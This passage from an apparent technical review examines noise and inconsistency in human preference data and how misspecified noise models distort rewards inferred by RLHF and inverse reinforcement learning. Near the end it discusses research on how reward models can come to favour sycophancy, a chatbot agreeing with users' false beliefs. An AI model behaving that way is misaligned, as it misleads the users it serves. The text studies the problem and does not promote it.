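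Both parts of the noise grew by a similar factor when people had six choices. Wang and Wilson suggest that payouts had less influence on the choice, since halving the weight on payouts has the same effect as doubling all the noise. Response times support this explanation. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which β depends on both how clear the evidence is and how much of it a person needs before choosing. Both changed when exploration was more useful, but the weaker influence of payouts on the evidence accounted for most of the extra variability.

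A more flexible model does not remove this variability either. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) fitted neural networks to about 1.27 million trials of the same kind of game from 1,392 people. The networks predicted choices better than the traditional model did, but choices were still less predictable when people had more left to make.

"Random" here means only that the payouts do not explain the choice. The 86% could include the effects of earlier games, of where people happened to look, and of imprecise learning, since someone may misjudge the same average differently from one time to the next. The figure therefore cannot be compared directly with the share that neuroscientists attributed to learning noise, and neither result gives a full breakdown of β. If a researcher adds learning noise, a value for information or a lapse rate to the model, the fitted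 β can change even though the person's choices are the same.

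## How consistently annotators repeat their own ratings

Developers train chatbots partly on the judgements of annotators, people who rate replies or choose between them. Researchers cannot measure an annotator's consistency from most datasets of these judgements, because the same person seldom judges the same item twice. In one small retest, people who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same reply in only 68% of them.

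### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, an annotator reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores replies. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, treating the scores as rewards, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards.

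The fitted rewards are the same whether individual annotators change their own ratings or consistently disagree with one another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the probability of each choice as a preference across the whole population, and each label as a random draw from that population.

Developers also tend to check annotators against other people. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI evaluated candidate annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how well they agreed with its researchers' rankings. This favours people who share the researchers' judgement, but it doesn't directly test whether annotators would give the same answers again. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that researchers measure how often annotators agree with themselves far more rarely than how often they agree with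 each other.

### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Agreement between annotators can't substitute for an annotator's agreement with their own earlier ratings, or vice versa. Suppose Ann and Ben each compare the same two replies twice, and each has a fixed probability of picking reply 1.

| Ann picks reply 1 | Ben picks reply 1 | Ann repeats her answer | Ben repeats his answer | Ann and Ben agree |
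|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 90% | 60% | 82% | 52% | 58% |

In the first row, Ann and Ben always repeat their own ratings but never agree with each other. In the last row, Ben agrees with Ann more often than he repeats his own ratings.

If all of Ann's and Ben's answers are independent draws with constant probabilities, their average self-agreement is at least as high as their agreement with each other. It is higher by the square of the difference between their probabilities, which is 9 percentage points in the last row. This may not hold if people change together. If new instructions lead Ann and Ben to reverse the same half of their answers, they can agree with each other perfectly before and after the change, while each repeats only half of their own earlier answers.

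In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44 on average. They agreed with one another at 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second.

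After correcting for chance, these annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels about four-fifths as much as they disagreed with one another. If the changes were random, most of the disagreement between annotators would come from noise in each person's own labelling. But some of the changes probably came from learning. Annotators often replaced a broad label, such as "liking", with a more specific one, and an AI model did slightly better on the other dialogues when given the second-round labels as examples than when given the first-round labels. The researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, which may have given annotators a reason to answer differently.

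Self-agreement can also vary between parts of the same task. In Shvets's experiment, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated this twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a similar scale, the expert's self-agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began and 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. Results from one expert cannot show how common this pattern is.

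### Different scores for similar items

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. They looked for inconsistency in two datasets where the same person had rated similar items.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models. People wrote their own prompts, saw up to four replies, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. A person rated the same reply to the same prompt twice only by accident, for example after starting two conversations with "Hello" and getting the same reply. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice.

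Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings and compared the scores each person had given. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 16.3 points |

Most of the pairs were not true repeats, so these percentages are not reversal rates. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 also had the same reply. The researchers asked people to score the replies, so giving different scores to different replies is not a reversal.

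The PRISM rate is also uncertain. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a wider set of 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent. Most of these pairs are probably different replies to the same prompt, since PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four replies in each, would give up to about 48,000 such pairs. The average difference of 23.7 points also seems to come from the wider set, since if 80% of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average.

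The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues used a language model to write versions of each prompt with different levels of harm, so similar prompts could deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts differed in harmfulness in four of the seven pairs. For example, people rated a request for pupils' personal details 23 points higher on average than a question about how the same school records and shares grades.

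The other three pairs are a better test, because their two versions seem to differ only in wording. In these pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One pair was about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person scored its two versions 100 and 0. The average scores for the two versions were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, which independent random error would not do.

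In another pair, about finding weaknesses in software, the two averages were almost equal (48 and 49), so random error is a more plausible explanation for the differences between each person's two scores. But those differences do not fit a single normal error like Thurstone's. About 37% of people gave scores more than 15 points apart. A normal error large enough to produce this would put about 7% of people more than 30 points apart, but the actual share was 22%. Most people were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority gave two very different scores. That minority may have lapsed, been much noisier than the rest, or thought the two versions really differed.

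### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful. In PluriHarms, annotators' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating, and the less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on average. If inconsistency made people more lenient, their errors would not cancel out, and a reward fitted to their ratings would also be too lenient.

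However, the measure of inconsistency behind these results is based on how much a person's ratings vary across all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy. It divides this variation by the variation expected among the same number of that person's ratings, picked at random from all themes. The prompts within a theme are not repeated or even closely matched, so someone who thinks that some privacy prompts are harmless and others are dangerous will get a high score, even if they would give exactly the same ratings a week later. The correlation is therefore little evidence about self-consistency.

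According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, counting a score above 50 as a vote for harmful. Their appendix says that 17 of the 150 labels (11%) flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two figures, although only the first filter removes inconsistent annotators. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some close cases, so even the 11% is not all due to inconsistency.

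### Absent, constructed and stable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several reasons why people answer inconsistently. Some people have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, as Converse argued about political opinions. Others construct a preference from whatever seems important at the time. People may also misread the item or misunderstand the scale. Genuine preferences should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, although some are not yet fully formed.

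To see how common each reason was, the researchers classified 44 pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, reply and model were identical.

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Error in the rating process | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
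| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected the 44 pairs for differing by at least 15 points, so the pairs do not show how often people contradict themselves. They would make up half of all identical pairs if there were 88, but a tenth if there were 440. One person can also contribute several pairs. For example, someone who gave the same greeting three different scores could contribute three. Some identical replies may also have appeared side by side, because PRISM shows two replies from the same model in later turns of a conversation.

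The classification also relies heavily on the researchers' judgement of what someone could plausibly care about. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, went into the "no preference" group. Ghafouri and colleagues take the strong link between content and classification as support for their categories, but they used the content to assign them. The scores could also have other explanations. For example, PRISM users rated several replies at once, so someone might give an ordinary greeting 100 beside three clumsy replies and 50 beside three better ones.

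Ghafouri and colleagues accept that random utility theory can describe constructed preferences. They write that if an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that the theory does not distinguish such cases from ones where the annotator has no preference, or responds to features that a reward model should ignore, such as the order of the replies.

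Defenders of the standard approach can say that a richer noise model would solve this, since it could give each annotator their own β and add terms for difficult items or for the position of a reply. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible, but argue that the different causes call for different remedies. For example, developers should discard answers that reflect no preference, but improve the question when people misunderstand it.

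In the Bradley–Terry model, two equally good replies and two replies that the annotator cannot judge both produce a choice probability of 50%. Treating the replies as equal is correct in the first case but may be wrong in the second, because one reply might contain a serious medical error that the annotator would care about if they noticed it.

Richer models also need data that can distinguish inconsistent annotators from those with unusual preferences. Suppose most annotators prefer long replies, but one always prefers short ones. If each pair appears only once, a model with the same rewards for everyone will give this person a low or even negative β. Repeating some of the pairs would show that the person is consistent.

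### Repeating comparisons after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a retest in which people compared the same replies twice. The study tested whether people prefer chatbot replies that use personal information from earlier conversations. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared a reply that used their stored memories with one that did not. They could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

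Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one reply. They could not see their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Changing to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the preference, so some of the other 32% may not be reversals. Even so, these annotators do not seem much more consistent than people choosing between gambles or political candidates.

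Graded noise predicts the difference between the first two rows, while a constant tremble would predict the same rate in both. If we treat every change as a reversal and assume all pairs in a row are equally difficult, β times the utility gap is about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better". The test also avoids one kind of circularity, because people stated the strength of their preference before anyone measured how often they repeated it.

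The sample is too small to show whether the two true rates differ. If they were equal and all 75 comparisons were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 74% for "slightly better". Each person contributed several comparisons, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The result is consistent with graded noise but adds little to the evidence from larger experiments with lotteries and kidney allocation.

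In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two replies at least twice disagreed more often with other annotators. They may have hesitated because the replies seemed about equally good. But disagreement between people is only indirect evidence of whether the hesitant annotators would have changed their own answers.

Because people repeated "slightly better" answers so unreliably, the memory researchers trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" answers. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people whose data was not used in training. People's inconsistency limits this accuracy. If people repeat 74% of their choices, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right only 74% to 85% of the time. It would reach 85% if all choices were equally uncertain, and 74% if people were certain about some pairs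 and chose at random on the rest.

### What duplicate items reveal about effort

Developers could measure self-consistency routinely by slipping duplicates into an annotator's ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Liu and colleagues propose using duplicates to estimate effort. In their model, an annotator pays attention to an item with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Even an attentive annotator may waver, and δ represents how much. The chance of giving the same answer to both copies is then

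P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose an annotator gives the same answer to 80% of duplicates, so that η(1 − δ) is 0.6. They might attend to only 60% of items and always answer those the same way, or they might attend to every item but have only an 89% chance of giving their usual answer, which makes δ 0.4. We can't tell from duplicates alone whether an annotator is careless or is careful but finds the comparisons hard.

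Liu and colleagues expect δ to be reasonably small, but they assume its value instead of measuring it. Participants in the kidney study reversed about 20% of their answers on controversial scenarios, apparently not because they were rushing. If they were fully attentive, their δ was about 0.4. An employer who assumed δ was zero would conclude that these participants were guessing on 40% of items.

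Using both easy and hard duplicates would help. On easy pairs, where one reply is obviously better, an attentive person should hardly waver, so δ is close to zero. If an annotator gives the same answer to 95% of easy duplicates, η is 0.9. If they do so for 80% of hard duplicates, δ for those pairs is about one third, assuming they pay equal attention to easy and hard pairs. The formula also treats attention as the same for both copies of a pair. If attention can lapse separately on each copy, η should be squared, and 95% agreement on easy duplicates implies that the person pays attention about 95% of the time.

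A short test can miss a careless annotator. Someone who pays attention to only 80% of items, and rates those consistently, will repeat their rating on 90% of duplicates. They will get through 20 duplicates without an inconsistency about 12% of the time.

The usual alternative is to compare an annotator's labels with an expert's, but disagreement with an expert can reflect a difference of opinion as well as carelessness. If the two have the same preferences on half of the pairs and opposite preferences on the other half, they will agree 50% of the time however hard the annotator works. Duplicates avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues also say that the performance of duplicates does not depend on how close the comparisons are, but that holds only if δ stays the same. With graded noise, δ rises as the utilities get closer. If the expert and the annotator have the same choice probability for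 every pair, the two methods are equally informative about effort, so the advantage of duplicates comes from differences in taste between people.

Repeating a comparison reveals carelessness only if careless annotators answer at random. An annotator who always picks the first reply will look perfectly consistent unless the repeat swaps the order of the replies. Someone who always picks the longer reply without reading either will look consistent even after the swap.

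## How a wrong noise model distorts inferred rewards

A machine that infers rewards from choices uses an assumed noise model to convert how often a person picks A over B into a difference in reward. If the person's errors follow a different rule, the conversion is wrong. Some mistakes scale all the rewards by the same factor, which doesn't change any choice based on them. Others distort the relative sizes of the differences between options, or even rank a worse option above a better one.

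### Trembles shrink large gaps

Suppose a person has a β of 1 but trembles, choosing at random, 10% of the time. Their reward for A is 1 higher than for B, and their reward for B is 3 higher than for C, so their reward for A is 4 higher than for C. The Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds for each pair as the difference in reward.

| Pair | True gap | Picks the better option | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
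| A and B | 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| B and C | 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| A and C | 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 |

Without trembles, this person would pick A over C 98.2% of the time. Trembles lower that figure by less than five percentage points but reduce the inferred gap by a third, because log-odds change quickly when the probability is near 100%.

The inferred gaps also contradict one another. The first two add up to 3.17, but the inferred gap between A and C is only 2.65. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so it cannot match all three percentages. If the machine sees each pair equally often, the best fit has gaps of 0.81, 2.11 and 2.92. The fitted model then overestimates how often the person will choose A over C (94.9%) and underestimates how often they will choose A over B (69.3%).

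### Trembles alone hide strength of preference

Now suppose the person has fixed preferences and no graded noise, but still trembles, choosing at random, on 10% of occasions. They pick the better option 95% of the time in every pair, so every inferred reward gap is 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, whether the person slightly prefers tea to coffee or strongly prefers coffee to vinegar.

The 2.94 reflects only the tremble rate. If the person trembled on 2% of occasions, every gap would appear as 4.60, and the machine would wrongly infer stronger preferences when the person was only more careful. With three options and equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model spaces them evenly, 2.31 apart, whatever the true spacing. The fitted order is correct, but these choices contain no information about strength of preference.

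A machine using the Bradley–Terry model infers how strong a preference is from how often the person errs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal the size of differences in reward, while comparisons without noise reveal only their order. It adds that the Boltzmann result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. If a person only trembles, erring at the same rate however large the difference in reward, the errors contain no information about the strength of the preference.

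### How a ranking can reverse

People make more errors when options are hard to compare, as experiments on similarity and complexity found, so β can differ between pairs. Suppose A is better than C by 2, but they are hard to compare, so β is 0.5. Suppose also that B is better than C by 1.5, and they are easy to compare, so β is 1.

| Pair | True gap | β | Picks the better option | Inferred gap if β is 1 |
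|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 1.5 |

A machine that assumes a single β will rank B above A, although the person values A more. Each comparison with C correctly shows which option the person prefers. The mistake arises when the machine uses those comparisons to rank A against B, because people can compare one of them with C more easily than the other.

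Enough direct comparisons between A and B can correct the order. Suppose these comparisons are easy too, so the person picks A 62% of the time. If the data include 100 choices for each of the other two pairs, the fitted model ranks A first only when there are also more than about 35 choices between A and B. With fewer, the indirect evidence from the other pairs outweighs the direct comparisons.

A constant tremble rate can also reverse a ranking if the machine observes choices between only some pairs of options. Suppose that for the earlier person, with a β of 1 and 10% trembles, A is better than C by 4 and B is better than C by 3.5. The machine observes choices between A and C, but it can compare B with C only through D, which lies halfway between them. It infers a gap of 2.65 between A and C instead of 4. It infers 1.49 for each of the two gaps of 1.75, which add up to 2.99, so it ranks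 B above A.

### Scale, trade-offs and order

Since choices reveal only the product of β and utility, an error in β alone just rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The machine will still make the right choice between any two options or gambles. But the scale matters if the machine adds up rewards from several people, because people with a higher β then count for more.

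An error that shrinks some gaps more than others can leave the order of the options intact but change choices between gambles. Suppose a machine acting for the person with true gaps of 1 and 3 must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A if it succeeds and C if it fails. B's true reward is three-quarters of the way from C's to A's, so the gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is above 75%. The table shows the chance of success the machine would require.

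| Person's noise | Pairs observed | Required chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| β of 1 and 10% trembles | All three, equally often | 72% |
| β of 1 and 10% trembles | Only those that include C | 86% |
| 10% trembles only | All three, equally often | 50% |
| 10% trembles only | Only those that include C | 100% |

The machine can therefore take too much or too little risk depending on which pairs it has seen, even when the person and the noise are the same. In the third row, it would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of success, although that gamble is worth only 2.4 more than C on average and B is worth 3 more than C.

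Some errors in the noise model cannot change the order of the inferred rewards. Suppose the chance of picking the better option depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, and the data contain every pair equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Of any two options, the one with higher utility is more likely to beat any given rival, so it wins more comparisons in total. Reversals like those above require either noise that differs between pairs or an uneven set of comparisons.

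This reasoning assumes that people usually choose the option they value more. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that people might not do so if the noise is lopsided. Suppose A seems better than B by 1 on 80% of occasions, and B seems better than A by 9 on the other 20%. The person picks A 80% of the time, but B is better by 1 on average. A Bradley–Terry fit would put A ahead by 1.39.

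Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that an analyst can infer nothing about preferences from choices alone without assuming something about the noise. They show that response times can sometimes replace such assumptions.

### Why more data does not help

More choices reduce random error, but the estimate still settles on the wrong value. For the gap of 4 that appears as 2.65, the 95% confidence interval would typically be about 1.9 to 3.4 with 100 choices and about 2.6 to 2.7 with 10,000. Neither interval contains the true value.

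Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the Bradley–Terry model converges to when people do not follow it. With unlimited data, the fitted rewards r minimise

Σ wᵢⱼ × D(pᵢⱼ ‖ p̂ᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the true chance of choosing i over j, p̂ᵢⱼ is the chance the model predicts from rᵢ − rⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is the share of the data that compares i with j. D is relative entropy, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, D can be zero for every pair and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, fitting the model means accepting larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the model fits the most frequent pairs best.

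In the first example, the fitted gaps were 0.81, 2.11 and 2.92 with equal numbers of comparisons. If the data include ten times as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair, the gaps become 0.74, 1.96 and 2.70. The person has not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of questions, which sets the weights.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 items whose true scores lay between −1 and 1. The choices followed the Bradley–Terry model in one version but not in the other. The table gives the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, in percentage points.

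| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry correct | Bradley–Terry wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The researchers designed the second version to have the same best-fitting rewards as the first, and the fitted rewards approached them in both. The experiment therefore confirms what the model converges to, but does not measure how much a wrong noise model can change the inferred rewards.

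According to the same paper, the Bradley–Terry model holds if, for a given prompt, the process that produces the preferred reply is independent of the process that produces the rejected one. Developers break this condition when they make a good reply by editing a bad one, because the two replies are then closely related.

Even when people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a similar problem can arise if the machine cannot represent their true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A chatbot with a limited number of adjustable parameters can represent only some sets of rewards, so the result of training again depends on how often each pair appears. Training can reverse preferences or leave the chatbot with a lower average reward than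 before.

### Whether small modelling errors stay small

Every model of human choice is at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct noise model can give badly wrong rewards, but that under certain assumptions the rewards will be nearly correct too. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers rewards from a sequence of actions, such as someone's moves in a game.

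The negative result applies when actions lie on a continuous scale. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate rewards. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large if the range of candidates is large enough. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take, so the result does not depend on the data containing an obvious slip.

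In their illustration, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ)

The machine has to infer θ. The reward is highest for low numbers when θ is close to 0 and for high numbers when θ is close to 1. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, except that when θ is below 0.001, numbers in a tiny window around, say, 0.9 become a billion times more likely. If the person picks 0.9, a machine that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that θ is close to 1. But the exception makes this choice far more probable when θ is below 0.001, so the correct inference is that θ is almost 0.

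If the window is a trillionth of a unit wide, the person picks a number inside it less than 0.1% of the time, so their overall behaviour is almost the same as the model's. But such a narrow window also makes the example contrived, because the machine would hardly ever receive the misleading observation. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the person's odd behaviour exactly where the machine's observation falls, and consider this unlikely in practice.

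Their positive result needs two assumptions. Exactly one reward must best explain the person's choices under the true model of their behaviour. Both the true and the assumed model must also be strongly log-concave, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy

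The relative entropy compares the person's actual choice probabilities with those the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The limit on the squared error in the inferred reward is proportional to this relative entropy, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the relative entropy to a quarter.

The second assumption is restrictive. A person with 10% trembles who chooses between two options picks each at least 5% of the time, however bad it is. The logarithm of that probability levels off as the option gets worse instead of bending downwards, so constant trembles violate the assumption. Boltzmann choice between two options satisfies it only if the reward gap has an upper limit. With a β of 1 and gaps of up to 4, c is about 0.018, so the squared error could be as much as 113 times the relative entropy. If the assumption fails,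 the theorem no longer limits the error in the inferred reward, although that error may still be small.

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred rewards, using three small grid worlds. A simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the goal's inferred value rose less than proportionally with the error in the model.

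They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated players who misjudged the engines' power or were still learning. They then collected flights from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these flights and treated it as the true model of human play. The inferred position became more accurate as they moved the machine's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this program.

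These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in some respects. The machine had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the correct answer. In practice, someone improving a model of human choice does not have the correct answer and could introduce one error while fixing another. Treating the ten people as a single player also removes any differences between them.

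### Assuming Boltzmann choice or perfect choice

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the noise model leave the useful conclusions intact, given unlimited data. They considered a weaker standard, where the inferred reward only has to identify the best policy (a policy is a rule for how to act in every situation), and a stricter one, where it has to rank all policies correctly.

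| Machine's assumption | Errors that still allow it to identify the best policy | Errors that still allow it to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Any noise, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Perfect choice | None | Impossible even if the person chooses perfectly |

The Boltzmann assumption tolerates more error in the noise model because it needs only the most frequent action to identify the best one. A person who trembles, occasionally choosing at random by mistake, still takes the best action most often, so the machine finds the best policy even though it misjudges the differences in reward between actions. By contrast, a machine that assumes perfect choice learns nothing about how the second-best action compares with the worst, because a perfect chooser takes neither.

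This tolerance covers only the environment in which the machine observed the person. In the reversal above, the machine correctly learns that A and B are both better than C. It goes wrong only when choosing between A and B, a choice it never observed the person make. Skalse and Abate likewise found that no standard model guarantees the right policy once actions have different consequences from those the machine observed.

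None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor, which is how much a person values the next period's rewards compared with today's. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.90 can take a loan that pays £9,000 now and costs £10,000 in the next period. If utility is proportional to money, they are indifferent between taking the loan and refusing it. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.91 values the loan at minus £100, so it has to infer a hidden benefit worth £100 to explain their indifference. If the loan is ten times larger, so is the inferred benefit, although the error in the discount factor is still only 0.01.

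The 2023 analysis treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is wrong, however slightly, about the discount factor or about how actions affect the environment.

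They also proved that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a difference in reward close to the maximum of 1. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, if β is 1 and A is better than B by 0.01, a person picks A 50.25% of the time. If B is better by 0.01, they pick A 49.75% of the time, so reversing the preference changes the choice probability by only half a percentage point.

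Mistaking one for the other would lose this person only 0.01, so a large distance on this scale does not always mean a large loss. The scale ignores the size of rewards because multiplying a reward by a constant does not change which policies are best. The theorems also describe the worst case across every possible reward. Skalse and Abate accept that the guarantees might improve if a machine could rule out some rewards in advance.

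This partly explains why their conclusions are much more pessimistic than those of Hong and colleagues, who proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect. In the grid worlds, the machine was given every part of the reward except the value of the goal, so it could not infer a nonexistent benefit elsewhere. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually explain the same behaviour equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error as the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can be close together but rank policies in opposite orders. These objections limit how far Hong and colleagues' result applies, but do not contradict it.

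A machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. If coffee has sold out but the machine's model still includes it as an option, the machine will treat an order for tea as evidence that the person prefers tea to coffee. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

### A counterexample with four replies

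In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied when annotators' comparisons produce a reward model that favours sycophancy, which is a chatbot's agreement with users' false beliefs. They averaged the log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing replies receive a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

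They then constructed a case in which the choices do not follow the model and the two measures have opposite signs. Replies a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The chatbot produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. These probabilities determine how often annotators compare each pair.

| Pair | Annotators prefer the first reply | Fitted model's prediction |
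|---|---|---|
| a and b | 49.1% | 43% |
| a and c | 41.4% | 40% |
| a and d | 12.6% | 50% |
| b and c | 35.6% | 47% |
| b and d | 98.0% | 58% |
| c and d | 5.6% | 60% |

The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards are −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d, so correcting replies average 0.07 higher.

The reversal comes mainly from b's 98% win rate against d, which has log-odds of 3.9, enough to make the overall average positive. But agreeing replies win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting replies. The Bradley–Terry fit depends on the number of wins, so it favours the correcting replies. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the average log-odds or the share of wins better measures what annotators want.

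The example is also unlikely to describe real people. Its annotators prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, by large enough margins to violate the triangle inequality for varying preferences (0.98 + 0.944 − 0.356 = 1.57, above the limit of 1). No random utility model could produce these percentages, nor could any group of people who each had a consistent ranking. The example proves that the sign can reverse, but the earlier reversal with A, B and C is more realistic because it requires only that some comparisons are harder than others.

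Shapira and colleagues also give a condition under which the sign must be right. Let ε be the fitted model's average error in predicting comparisons between agreeing and correcting replies, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Agreeing replies will have a higher average reward if

average log-odds > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, average log-odds of 0.23 are enough. In the four-reply example, the average error is about 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the average log-odds would have to exceed 8.8. The condition is therefore useful when the Bradley–Terry model is nearly correct and no comparison is too one-sided. Developers can estimate the error only if they know the true choice probabilities, which requires many judgements of each pair.

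## Reward inference with real and simulated choosers, and attempts to correct it

A machine that treats a person's consistent bias as random error can end up with worse estimates of their rewards than it had before seeing any choices. Researchers have shown this with simulated people, whose true rewards they know. They have also proposed several corrections, which share the problem that choices alone often can't show whether an odd choice comes from noise, a bias or an unusual value.

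### Simulated people with known biases

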